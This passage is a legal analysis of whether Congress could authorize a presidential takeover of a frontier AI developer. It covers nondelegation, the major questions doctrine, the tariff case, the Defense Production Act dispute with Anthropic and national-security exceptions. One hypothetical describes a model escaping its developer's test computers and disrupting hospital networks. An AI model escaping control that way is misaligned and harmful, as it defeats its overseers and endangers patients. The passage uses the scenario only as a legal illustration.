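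Some of the founders plainly argued from a nondelegation doctrine, so the claim that they had none seems too strong. The claim that they had a strict one is even weaker, because Congress kept passing laws that would be hard to reconcile with it. A fact-based trigger does fairly well on either view, because whether a model can break into a power company is at least as much a question of fact as what a farm was worth in 1798.

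The history offers less guidance on control powers, because the early laws at the center of the dispute did not put the president in charge of private businesses. Wurman would allow Congress more leeway over the means an official uses than over the purpose or reach of the power, which favors the government. But he endorses a test Madison proposed in 1800 when he attacked the law on expelling foreigners. Madison asked whether an act contained the details and rules that belong in a real law, especially an act that leaves property "deprived of its value to the owner". A federal takeover could easily deprive an AI company's owners of that value.

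### Where the votes stand

For a while after *Gundy*, Gorsuch's test seemed to have majority support. Roberts and Thomas had joined his dissent, and Alito was willing to reconsider the old approach. In November 2019 Kavanaugh wrote that the dissent had "raised important points that may warrant further consideration in future cases". Mortenson and Bagley counted a possible majority of five. Amy Coney Barrett then replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had joined Kagan's plurality.

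In *Consumers' Research*, however, Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett all joined Kagan's opinion applying the existing test. The Court did not vote on Gorsuch's alternative, but he ended his dissent by urging it to return to the older rules "Someday, soon".

In his separate opinion, Kavanaugh sounded less interested in a new test than he had in 2019. He noted that the existing test had lasted 97 years, perhaps because nobody could agree on a workable replacement, or because a stricter test might weaken the president's authority to carry out laws. He added that the existing test was "not toothless". Roberts joined both Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* and Kagan's opinion in 2025, without writing separately in either case. Barrett did not write separately in 2025 either, although as a law professor she had argued for firmer limits on letting the president suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge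 a detention in court.

Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito are on record as wanting to revisit the test. Thomas has since set out his own theory, based on core legislative power, in a 2026 opinion. The other six justices have applied the existing test without saying in that case whether they would keep it if a challenger asked them to replace it.

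## The major questions doctrine and the need for express words

A developer could defeat a takeover without a stricter nondelegation doctrine by arguing that Congress never granted the power the president is using. This argument is strongest under the major questions doctrine, which requires an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it, not just that a statute's words could cover it.

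The major questions doctrine concerns which powers Congress has granted in a statute, whereas the nondelegation doctrine limits which powers it may grant. If a court rules against a president under the major questions doctrine, the president loses only the disputed power, and the statute stays in force for its ordinary uses.

Three recent cases show how the doctrine works. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide move away from coal. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), it held that authority to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that the power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the secretary of education cancel $430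 billion of debt.

In each case the statute's words could have covered what the officials did. Closing coal plants, for example, does reduce emissions. But the justices doubted that Congress would have left so large a decision to an agency in such general language.

### The tariff case

The newest case, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under IEEPA, a president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat may freeze foreign property, block transactions and "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods, among other things.

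In early 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. The drug tariff was 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. The trade-deficit tariff was at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. Less than a week after setting the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods at 34 percent, he raised it to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. With the drug tariff, which had risen to 20 percent, the total on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

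Several small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined its central part, on the statute's wording.

Roberts agreed that "regulate" is a broad word, but said people do not usually understand it to include taxing. Many federal laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one where that power included the power to tax. For instance, the government conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may not tax securities trading, though it may regulate it. Congress also put "regulate" in a list of nine verbs, and none of the other eight lets the president raise revenue. IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading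 would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

### Signs of overreach

In a separate part of his opinion, Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. He pointed to several signs that the president was claiming more than Congress had given:

- The power to tax is one of Congress's core powers, and the government admitted that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime.
- When Congress had let presidents set tariffs before, it had used words such as "duty" and imposed strict limits. Some laws cap the rate at 15 or 50 percent, one has a 150-day time limit, and several require an investigation first.
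- The government's reading had no such limits. The president only had to declare an emergency, and the government argued that courts could not review the declaration. Congress could end the emergency only with enough votes to override a veto.
- No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in its nearly fifty years. Nixon's lawyers had relied on an older law with the same wording to defend a 1971 tariff, but only after someone sued, and that tariff was 10 percent and lasted less than five months.
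- The stakes were enormous by the government's own account. It cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, roughly nine times the amount at issue in the student debt case.

Roberts also rejected the government's proposed exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs.

Gorsuch wrote that a president can lose even if some of these signs are missing, and he agreed with the dissenters that tariffs are a subject presidents know well. Still, the signs suggest that judges examining a takeover of an AI company would ask whether any president had used the statute this way, how Congress had granted similar powers before, and whether the claimed power had any limit.

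### How many justices used the doctrine

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in IEEPA's key provision, which combine into 99 actions a president may take. Ninety-eight of them don't involve raising money, so reading the remaining one to allow tariffs would make it "the odd man out". She also argued that a president who could set any tariff under IEEPA could ignore all the limits in the tariff laws. Jackson agreed, and added that the committee reports on the bill described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

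Gorsuch wrote that Kagan had nearly applied the doctrine herself, because she also considered how large the claimed power was and whether any president had used it before. Kagan denied that she had come to accept the doctrine. She objects to it when judges use it to override the best reading of a statute. In this case she thought the president lost under the best reading, without any need for the doctrine.

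Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is not binding precedent because only three justices joined it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The doctrine is still good law, since majorities applied it in the coal and student debt cases. The three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, also accept it, though they thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy it.

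So six justices accept some version of the doctrine, but they split evenly over the tariffs. A developer fighting a takeover would be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone. It should also argue, as Kagan did, that the president's reading of the statute is wrong even without any special rule. Mostly the same facts support both arguments.

### Barrett and Gorsuch on what the doctrine is for

Barrett and Gorsuch disagree about why the doctrine exists, and their disagreement affects how explicit a takeover statute would need to be.

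Gorsuch sees the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's power to make law. He compares the president to an agent acting for someone else, and argues that courts have long required agents to show express authority for anything extraordinary. Some of his examples resemble a takeover. In a 1786 English case, Parliament had given the company that regulated knife makers broad authority over its members. The company adopted a bylaw allowing searches of their workshops, then seized forks it considered badly made. Lord Mansfield ruled that a power to make people forfeit their goods was extraordinary, so Parliament had to confer it expressly. In 1837, a New York court applied the same rule to a railroad company that had declared 2,700 of its shares forfeited.

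He also argues, as a practical matter, that Congress can grant the president a power that a court mistakenly denies, but may be unable to take back one that a court mistakenly allows, because the president can veto the bill.

Barrett regards the doctrine as part of reading any text sensibly. Her best-known example is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would say it goes beyond the instruction. Barrett argues that a reasonable reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress would likewise expect Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. But she would not reject the most natural reading of a statute to keep power away from the president, because she thinks courts should not block a grant of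 power that the Constitution lets Congress make.

Gorsuch replied that common sense cannot explain the example, because roller coasters plainly are fun. The trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is acting for the parents. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip would probably be fine. His point is good, but Barrett can accept most of it, because she says that legal background, including the Constitution, is part of the context a reader should consider.

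In practice, Barrett and Gorsuch differ over how clear Congress must be. Barrett thinks "less obvious" clues can sometimes show that Congress granted a major power, and she understands Gorsuch to require precise words every time. Gorsuch denies that he wants magic words. He says "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff", but he insists on specific rather than general language.

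Suppose Congress let the president "take control" of an AI developer and, elsewhere in the statute, set aside money for "new models trained during a period of federal control". Barrett might treat the funding as good evidence that the president may order new training, but Gorsuch might want Congress to say so directly. A careful drafter would expressly authorize new training, since wording that satisfies Gorsuch would also satisfy Barrett.

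### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On February 24, 2026, four days after the tariff decision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a much older statute, the Defense Production Act, against the AI company Anthropic. He met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the act. Rozenshtein (2026) set out the legal arguments the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

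The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract that barred it from using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Rozenshtein thought the government most likely wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions. It could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

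Title I of the act lets the president compel contracts. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary", and require a company to fill defense orders before others. The government regularly uses this last power, and nobody disputed that it could use it to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for Claude.

The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms, because the model would not change and Congress let the president set "conditions" when allocating services. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, so the government was demanding something the company does not offer to anyone. The act's regulations give each side some support. By default, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a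 buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

The text is unclear on whether the president can make a company supply a new product. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have read it to allow this. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks Congress should have stated such a power clearly and did not. Rozenshtein concluded that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government on the contract terms, but a retrained model would look much more like a new product.

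### How the doctrine applies to the Defense Production Act

The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic less with the contract terms than with retraining, partly because a dispute over one contract could look small beside the leading cases. Those cases involved tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, or rules for millions of people. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the political stakes were high because the dispute was about autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, but a judge could answer that the order itself did not decide those policies.

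The government would also have a stronger text than it had in the tariff case. There, it cited a 1962 trade law under which the president may "take such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports, which the Court read in 1976 to allow license fees. Roberts answered in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Title I of the Defense Production Act does have such language, but the 1962 law also mentioned duties in a neighboring provision, so the Court had a specific word to read alongside the general ones. The closest equivalent for retraining is the Defense Production Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. The government could cite that definition, though it is an obscure place to put a power to redesign a company's main product.

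Past practice supports Anthropic. According to Baker, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills gaps in court procedure, and a judge in New York refused to issue the order because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The Defense Production Act is a better basis for such an order because Congress clearly meant it to compel companies, but it is less clear that Congress meant it to compel them to redesign their products.

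According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), current law also requires the president to find, before using Title I, that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. "Scarce" is an awkward description of a model that a company can copy, although the computing hardware needed to run it may well be scarce.

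A takeover of the whole company under Title I should fail. Congress put the power to requisition property in a separate title, which it let lapse in 1953 when it renewed Title I, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. If the president could seize a company by "allocating" its facilities, Congress would hardly have needed a requisition power. This argument has the same structure as Kagan's about the tariff laws, so it might persuade justices who dislike the major questions doctrine.

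It would also apply to an order to surrender a model's weights. The government might call the order a purchase rather than a seizure. But a developer that sells only access to its model could reply that the weights are an item it does not supply.

Few companies would want to test these arguments. Refusing to obey an order under the act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Baker points out that the threat alone may make a company give in before a court decides what the statute means.

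### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In December 2025, Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved it to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress passed the bill by large majorities, and it became law on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026).

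The renewal appears to have taken effect. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the package extended a cybersecurity law to the same date, as the committee's text had proposed. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still using the act in October to finance energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. So Title I probably remains available until December 11, and will lapse then unless Congress extends it again.

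A lapse in the Defense Production Act would matter to an AI company under federal pressure. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to contracts that lack them. They can arguably still place orders under priority contracts they have already awarded. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the act lapsed in October and November 2025.

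A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 and allow the president to use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service says the change could narrow the use of Title I. But the bill would limit only when the president may use Title I, and the president could often meet that condition by declaring an emergency. It would not settle whether the president may order a company to retrain a model.

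### What a new statute would change

Congress could avoid many of these problems by passing a takeover statute written for AI. A court could hardly say that Congress had hidden a power over AI developers in a law about AI developers, and it could not count decades of disuse against a new statute. The sample clause, which lets the president "take control of the developer and direct its operations", passes the first test because it plainly authorizes the president to put the government in charge of the company.

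But judges look at the particular power the president claims, and the clause's two verbs are very general. The dictionary definition of "regulate" that the justices discussed in *Learning Resources* includes "control" and "direct", and IEEPA's list of powers includes "direct and compel". This language did not persuade the Court that Congress had granted a different kind of power, the power to impose tariffs. The president's lawyers would have a better argument here, because most orders the president might want to issue are closer to controlling a company than a tariff is to regulating imports. Three kinds of order would still be vulnerable to legal challenge.

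A developer could argue that a clause letting the president "take control" of the company allows him to overrule its board but not to appoint a new one. The government can control a company through its existing leaders, even though "take control" suggests that somebody new is in charge. In the steel seizure of 1952, Commerce Secretary Sawyer left the steel companies' presidents to run the mills. Directors also normally answer to shareholders, whom the clause does not mention.

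Taking the weights is harder to defend. On a plain reading, the president could probably direct employees to copy them to a government server, because that is an instruction about the company's work. The developer would reply that running a business does not include taking its property. The government would also keep the copy after the takeover ended, while ordinary management decisions usually have no permanent effect. Gorsuch's old cases about forks and shares support the developer, because in both the body that took the property had broad power to regulate but no express power to take it.

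An order to train new models would revive the dispute about existing and new products. A court could read "its operations" to cover only what the company was already doing. Since a frontier developer trains new models all the time, a court might allow an order to continue that work. It would be much less likely to allow an order to build a model for choosing military targets if the company had always refused such work.

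### Powers that Congress should name

Congress can prevent most of these disputes by naming each power it wants the president to have. The wording in the last column of this table is invented for illustration.

| Power | Why the sample clause may not be enough | Express wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model or limit access to it | Little doubt, since this is part of running the business | "suspend or restrict access to the system" |
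| Stop training | Little doubt, for the same reason | "halt the training of any covered system" |
| Obtain the weights | Taking property differs from managing it | "take possession of, copy and store the weights" |
| Replace the leadership | Officials can control a company through its existing managers | "remove and appoint directors and officers" |
| Order new or altered models | "Operations" may mean only existing work | "require the developer to train or modify a system" |
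| Use a model despite the company's restrictions | The restrictions may be part of the product | "provide the system regardless of any usage policy" |
| Use computing hardware | Another company may own the data center | "use facilities that the developer owns or leases" |
| Acquire or vote the shares | Control does not require ownership | "acquire the developer's shares" or "vote" them |

If Congress only wants to stop dangerous systems, it could name the first three of these powers and leave out the rest. To write the list, members would have to decide whether they want a dangerous model locked away or used.

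A list has a disadvantage for the executive, because judges may treat any power missing from it as one Congress withheld. In the tariff case, the majority thought it significant that Congress had named so many specific powers in IEEPA but not tariffs. If Congress named the power to suspend a model but not the power to copy its weights, the president would have a weaker claim to the weights than under the vague sample clause.

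A general phrase at the end of the list, such as "and any other measure the President considers necessary", might support minor measures that resemble those listed, such as changing the locks on a server room. It would probably not support a forced sale of the company, because the doctrine makes judges doubt that general words grant major powers. It would also bring back the open-ended discretion that makes the sample clause vulnerable under the nondelegation doctrine.

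### Why clear words are not enough

Suppose Congress took the need for clarity seriously and passed this version:

> When the President finds that a developer's AI system endangers national security, the President may remove the developer's directors, take its weights and order it to train any new system, for as long as the President chooses.

A president who did any of these things would have little trouble with the major questions doctrine, because Congress would have expressly granted the powers. Under the nondelegation doctrine, however, this version is no better than the original and possibly worse. It still doesn't define the danger or specify how the president should choose among the powers. Naming the powers also removes ambiguity that might have led a court to read the statute narrowly. Since Congress must provide more guidance when it grants more power, listing several drastic powers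 draws attention to how little guidance the statute gives.

*Panama Refining* is the best example of a clear grant of power that the Supreme Court still struck down. The statute plainly allowed the president to ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced in excess of state limits, but Congress had not said when he should do so.

In the tariff case, Gorsuch treated the two doctrines as separate requirements. He wrote in a footnote that even if the president had satisfied the major questions doctrine, the nondelegation problems would have been "just as acute". The Court did not have to decide the nondelegation issue because it found that Congress had not granted a tariff power. If Congress now passed a law saying that the president may set any tariff on any country for any reason, it would supply that power, but the justices would still face the nondelegation issue.

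Congress's existing tariff laws are a better model. Roberts observed that they grant the power "clearly and with careful constraints". A takeover statute could do the same by attaching a limit to each power it names. It could let the president take the weights only to prevent their theft or misuse, and require the president to return or destroy every copy when the takeover ends. It could also let the president remove directors only after they refuse a lawful order, and require retraining only to remove the dangerous ability that justified the takeover.

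An expiry date for the statute itself would also help, though it would not specify how the president should use the power. It would ease Gorsuch's concern that Congress cannot take back a power if the president vetoes the repeal, because the power would end unless Congress voted to renew it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950. Each renewal gave Congress a chance to rewrite or withdraw the Act's powers.

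## Whether national security loosens the limits

Most of the precedents so far concern matters such as poultry, phone bills and power plants. A government lawyer defending the sample clause would say that judges should relax the rules when the subject is national security. The argument runs like this:

1. The president has independent constitutional powers over security and foreign affairs.
2. Congress may therefore give the president more discretion in those fields, with less guidance.
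3. Control of frontier AI is a security matter.
4. A takeover statute therefore needs less guidance than an ordinary domestic law.

The meaning of "security" changes during the argument, although each step sounds reasonable. The word first refers to particular powers that the Constitution gives the president, but when the argument turns to AI, it covers anything that affects the country's safety, including many things the president has no power to control alone.

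### The president's own powers

The president commands the armed forces, negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, and may have some other foreign-affairs powers that the Constitution does not list. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, regulate foreign commerce and punish offenses against the law of nations. The president's independent power therefore covers only part of foreign affairs, and it does not clearly extend to running a company inside the United States. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though American troops were fighting in Korea.

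### Where the looser standard comes from

The usual authority for the looser standard is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1936, the year after the poultry case. Congress had let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress must often allow the president a freedom in foreign affairs that "would not be admissible were domestic affairs alone involved".

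The Court said something similar in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about passports for travel to Cuba. It said that Congress, when legislating on foreign affairs, must "paint with a brush broader than that it customarily wields in domestic areas", but warned that this does not allow Congress to leave the executive wholly unrestricted. In *Loving v. United States* (1996), a soldier under a military death sentence argued that Congress could not let the president choose the factors that make a murderer eligible for execution. The Court disagreed, largely because the president already commands the armed forces.

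Justice Kavanaugh cited all three cases in his separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court's phone-charge decision. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has played "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy because of the president's constitutional responsibilities and "independent Article II authority". He added that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in those areas either. In his view, Congress normally wants the president to have flexibility to protect the country, and it spells out limits when it wants them.

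These precedents support a looser standard, but the laws behind them were narrower than the sample clause, which requires only a finding. Justice Gorsuch described the Curtiss-Wright statute in *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court's tariff case. It covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required the president to make a finding about peace after consulting other American republics.

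The government has a better precedent for the clause's wording in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). A 1962 trade law let the president adjust imports of a product so that they would not "threaten to impair the national security", and the Court held that this was enough guidance. That phrase is very close to "endangers national security". But the trade law requires an official investigation first and allows only one kind of response, a change to imports. Congress had specified the remedy fairly definitely despite describing the danger vaguely, as in most of the cases the government can cite.

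### The exceptions Roberts rejected

In the tariff case, the government asked for two exceptions to the major questions doctrine, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts rejected both for different reasons.

He noted that the government had already lost the same argument about emergencies in the student debt case. He quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and said that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA, the statute behind the tariffs, are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. This reasoning would apply easily to AI, since a president could declare an emergency over a new model and keep the emergency in force for years.

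Roberts's answer on foreign affairs was much narrower. He accepted that the president has some independent power in that area, and that Congress may well intend to give the president flexibility in many security matters. But the government had admitted that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress had given away its tariff power in vague words. He left aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs", so a developer could not cite this passage as a general rejection of the security argument.

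Kavanaugh doubted that this part of the opinion, which had only three votes, would bind later courts. By his count, the other six justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, so he called its future there "at least an open question".

Kavanaugh mainly argued that the Court had never before used the doctrine against a foreign affairs statute. He relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court read Congress's general authorization to use force after the September 11 attacks as allowing the military to detain an American citizen who had joined the Taliban, although the authorization did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, although it found that no statute specifically authorized him to do so.

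He also said that the nondelegation doctrine gives Congress more room in foreign affairs, though he did not claim that it disappears there. He thought IEEPA satisfied the doctrine because Congress had required an unusual threat from abroad and a declared emergency, and had added a default one-year limit, a list of exceptions and reports to Congress. The sample clause has none of these.

Kavanaugh's reasons for calling the tariffs a foreign affairs matter do not apply well to a takeover. IEEPA deals expressly with foreign threats, the tariffs applied only to imports, and the president used them in negotiations with other governments. An order to an American company about a model it trained in the United States might have none of those features. Still, Kavanaugh wrote of "national security" as well as foreign policy and acknowledged that most actions in both fields have large domestic effects,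 so he might be willing to apply his reasoning to cases unlike his examples.

### Whose power, or what purpose

Gorsuch partly agrees. As in *Gundy*, he would allow more discretion when a statute overlaps with a power the president already has, and he thinks the major questions doctrine may be weaker there too. He explained *Hamdi* that way, because detaining enemy fighters is a traditional part of waging war and the president is commander in chief. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court also thought the president had independent power to settle claims with foreign governments.

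He would not loosen the rules just because the president has a foreign policy purpose. He imagined a law that could arguably be read to let the president borrow and spend money freely in peacetime. Under Kavanaugh's approach, he argued, the major questions doctrine would not apply to this law if the president could use the money to influence allies or enemies. He also asked whether the coal and vaccine cases would count as foreign affairs, since climate change and pandemics cross borders.

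Kavanaugh replied that words like "inherent" and "independent" have no settled meaning, and that tying the doctrine to them would be "jurisprudentially chaotic". Earlier cases had only separated internal affairs from external ones. His complaint is fair, because lawyers could argue for a long time about whether stopping a dangerous model is part of a commander in chief's job.

For AI, though, Gorsuch's objection to a test based on purpose is stronger. Almost any frontier model matters to foreign rivals, so a president could find a foreign policy reason for nearly any order to the company that built it. Kavanaugh's preferred dividing line does not clearly help the government either. He quoted Jackson's observation that a "strict limitation" still applies to delegations over internal affairs, and managing an American company looks like an internal affair.

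### Thomas's theory

Justice Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent and added a broader theory. He thinks the nondelegation doctrine protects only "core legislative power", meaning the power to make rules under which the government may deprive people of life, liberty or property. He bases this on the vesting clause and on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which he traces to Magna Carta. One of his examples is an English case from 1611. The king had banned new buildings in London by proclamation, and Chief Justice Coke ruled that the king could not create an offense without Parliament.

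Thomas argues that Congress may hand its other powers to the president, and that early Congresses often did. In 1790, Congress let the president borrow up to $12 million, and in 1791 it let him raise 2,000 troops. Thomas regards importing goods as a privilege that the government may grant or refuse, so he thinks Congress could also delegate the power to set tariffs.

This theory supported the president on tariffs but would work against him in a federal takeover of an AI company. A developer's weights, computers and cash are private property. Congress's most obvious source of authority over an American AI company is its power to regulate interstate commerce, which Thomas lists among the powers Congress cannot delegate, no matter how clearly it writes the law.

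The government could object that Thomas defines core legislative power as making general rules, while a takeover is an order to a single company. But he also says the government may not take away private rights on the basis of "a rule (or a will) not enacted by the legislature". Under the sample clause, Congress would have enacted the trigger, but the orders to the company would come from the president's will.

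The government's best argument would be that the takeover is an exercise of a war power. Thomas includes raising and supporting armies among the powers that Congress may delegate, and Gorsuch understands the theory to cover declaring war too. A statute authorizing the takeover of developers to supply the military in wartime might qualify. But the argument might still fail, because Thomas considers these powers delegable on the ground that they do not involve setting rules for taking away private rights, and seizing a company takes its owners' property whatever Congress calls it. Thomas does not discuss such a seizure in his dissent.

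Gorsuch replied that Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted" and lists them together, without dividing them into core powers and others. The founders used the word "legislative" for many powers that Thomas would let Congress give away. Alexander Hamilton, for instance, wrote of "the legislative power of regulating trade with foreign nations". In 1798, four members of the House objected that a bill letting the president raise up to 10,000 troops improperly delegated legislative power, and nobody answered that the rule against delegation did not apply to armies. Gorsuch added that in 1928 the Court had tested a tariff law for an intelligible principle, which would have been pointless if tariffs were exempt.

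Thomas answered that the founders often used "legislative" loosely, and that the laws early Congresses passed are better evidence than objections in debate. Several of those laws did leave the president almost complete discretion, which supports his point, but they do not show why Congress could do this. Members might have thought the nondelegation doctrine did not apply, or that capping a loan at $12 million satisfied it.

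Brandon Johnson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a different criticism in Notice & Comment's *Vesting Clause Asymmetry in Justice Thomas's Learning Resources Dissent*. He faults Thomas for reading the president's "executive Power" broadly, as everything the phrase historically covered, while reading Congress's "legislative Powers" narrowly. Many of the powers Thomas says Congress can delegate once belonged to the British king. Johnson argues that the framers gave them to Congress as a "deliberate anti-monarchical design choice", which Thomas's theory would make easy to undo. Johnson also criticizes the nondelegation doctrine, which he thinks gives judges too much power over how Congress writes laws.

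*How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is more sympathetic. It concedes that Thomas divides Congress's powers by "a line that appears nowhere in the text", but finds it plausible that some of those powers are really executive. It also agrees with Kavanaugh on foreign affairs.

### War, accidents and exports

The security argument is much stronger for some uses of the sample clause than for others. The table compares three uses. The entries for the justices are predictions based on their opinions, since none has ruled on a case like these.

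| | Seizure in wartime | Peacetime takeover over accident risk | Ban on exporting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's own power | Considerable, as commander in chief | Little | Some, if it is part of diplomacy or war |
| Gorsuch | May loosen the test | Ordinary test | Ordinary test, unless it overlaps with a presidential power |
| Kavanaugh | Looser test | Uncertain | Looser test |
| Thomas | Depends on whether he accepts it as a war power | Congress may not delegate | Congress may delegate |

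Suppose Congress has declared war, and a developer refuses to let the military use its model. A statute that let the president run the company until the war ended would relate closely to his role as commander in chief, and the government could cite the 1919 ruling on the wartime telephone takeover. It could also cite *Hamdi* to argue that a general grant of war powers includes the usual methods of war. That comparison is weaker because Congress passed specific laws for seizing railroads, telephone systems and factories during the world wars, which suggests that nobody thought a declaration of war included that power. Even a looser standard would probably cover only orders with some connection to the fighting.

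Suppose the country is at peace, and a model escapes from its developer's test computers and disrupts several hospital networks, with no foreign government involved. The danger could be worse than many wars, but a serious danger does not give the president a power the Constitution assigns to Congress. The ordinary rules should apply here, including the rule that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Government lawyers would reply that a hostile state might exploit the same weakness. That may well be true, but the same is true of banks and chemical plants, and accepting the argument would turn most industrial safety laws into foreign affairs statutes.

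An order forbidding a developer to send its weights abroad is the easiest of the three to defend. It resembles the arms embargo in *Curtiss-Wright*, and Thomas cites a 1795 law that let the president permit exports of arms and cannon despite a general ban. Gorsuch would point out that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so he might not loosen the test at all. But a statute limited to exports could pass the ordinary test fairly easily, because Congress would have chosen the remedy and the owners would keep control of the company. A ruling upholding that statute would not justify the government in dismissing the developer's managers or choosing what its researchers build.

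The sample clause covers all three situations in the same words. If a court relaxed its standard for the whole clause because of the war case, the relaxed standard would also apply to the hospital accident. Congress could avoid this by writing separate provisions, one granting broad discretion over exports and wartime supply and another giving detailed instructions for a takeover at home.

### The ruling on Anthropic's supply-chain label

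A recent ruling against Anthropic bears on how closely judges check the executive's claim that something threatens security. On March 3, 2026, after the company had refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

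ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on September 25 that the D.C. Circuit had ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as concluding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the statute covers. Judge Rao, who has argued elsewhere against open-ended delegation, joined him, and Judge Henderson dissented.

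The case was about procurement. The Pentagon used a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing to keep a product out of its own information systems, including those its contractors work on. Anthropic kept its managers, its weights and its other customers. Buyers can normally choose their suppliers fairly freely, so a court could defer to the Pentagon on which software to use without deferring to a president who wants to run the company that makes it. In April, when the same court refused to suspend the label during the case, it described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the news site MeriTalk. The owners of a developer under federal control could show much greater harm.

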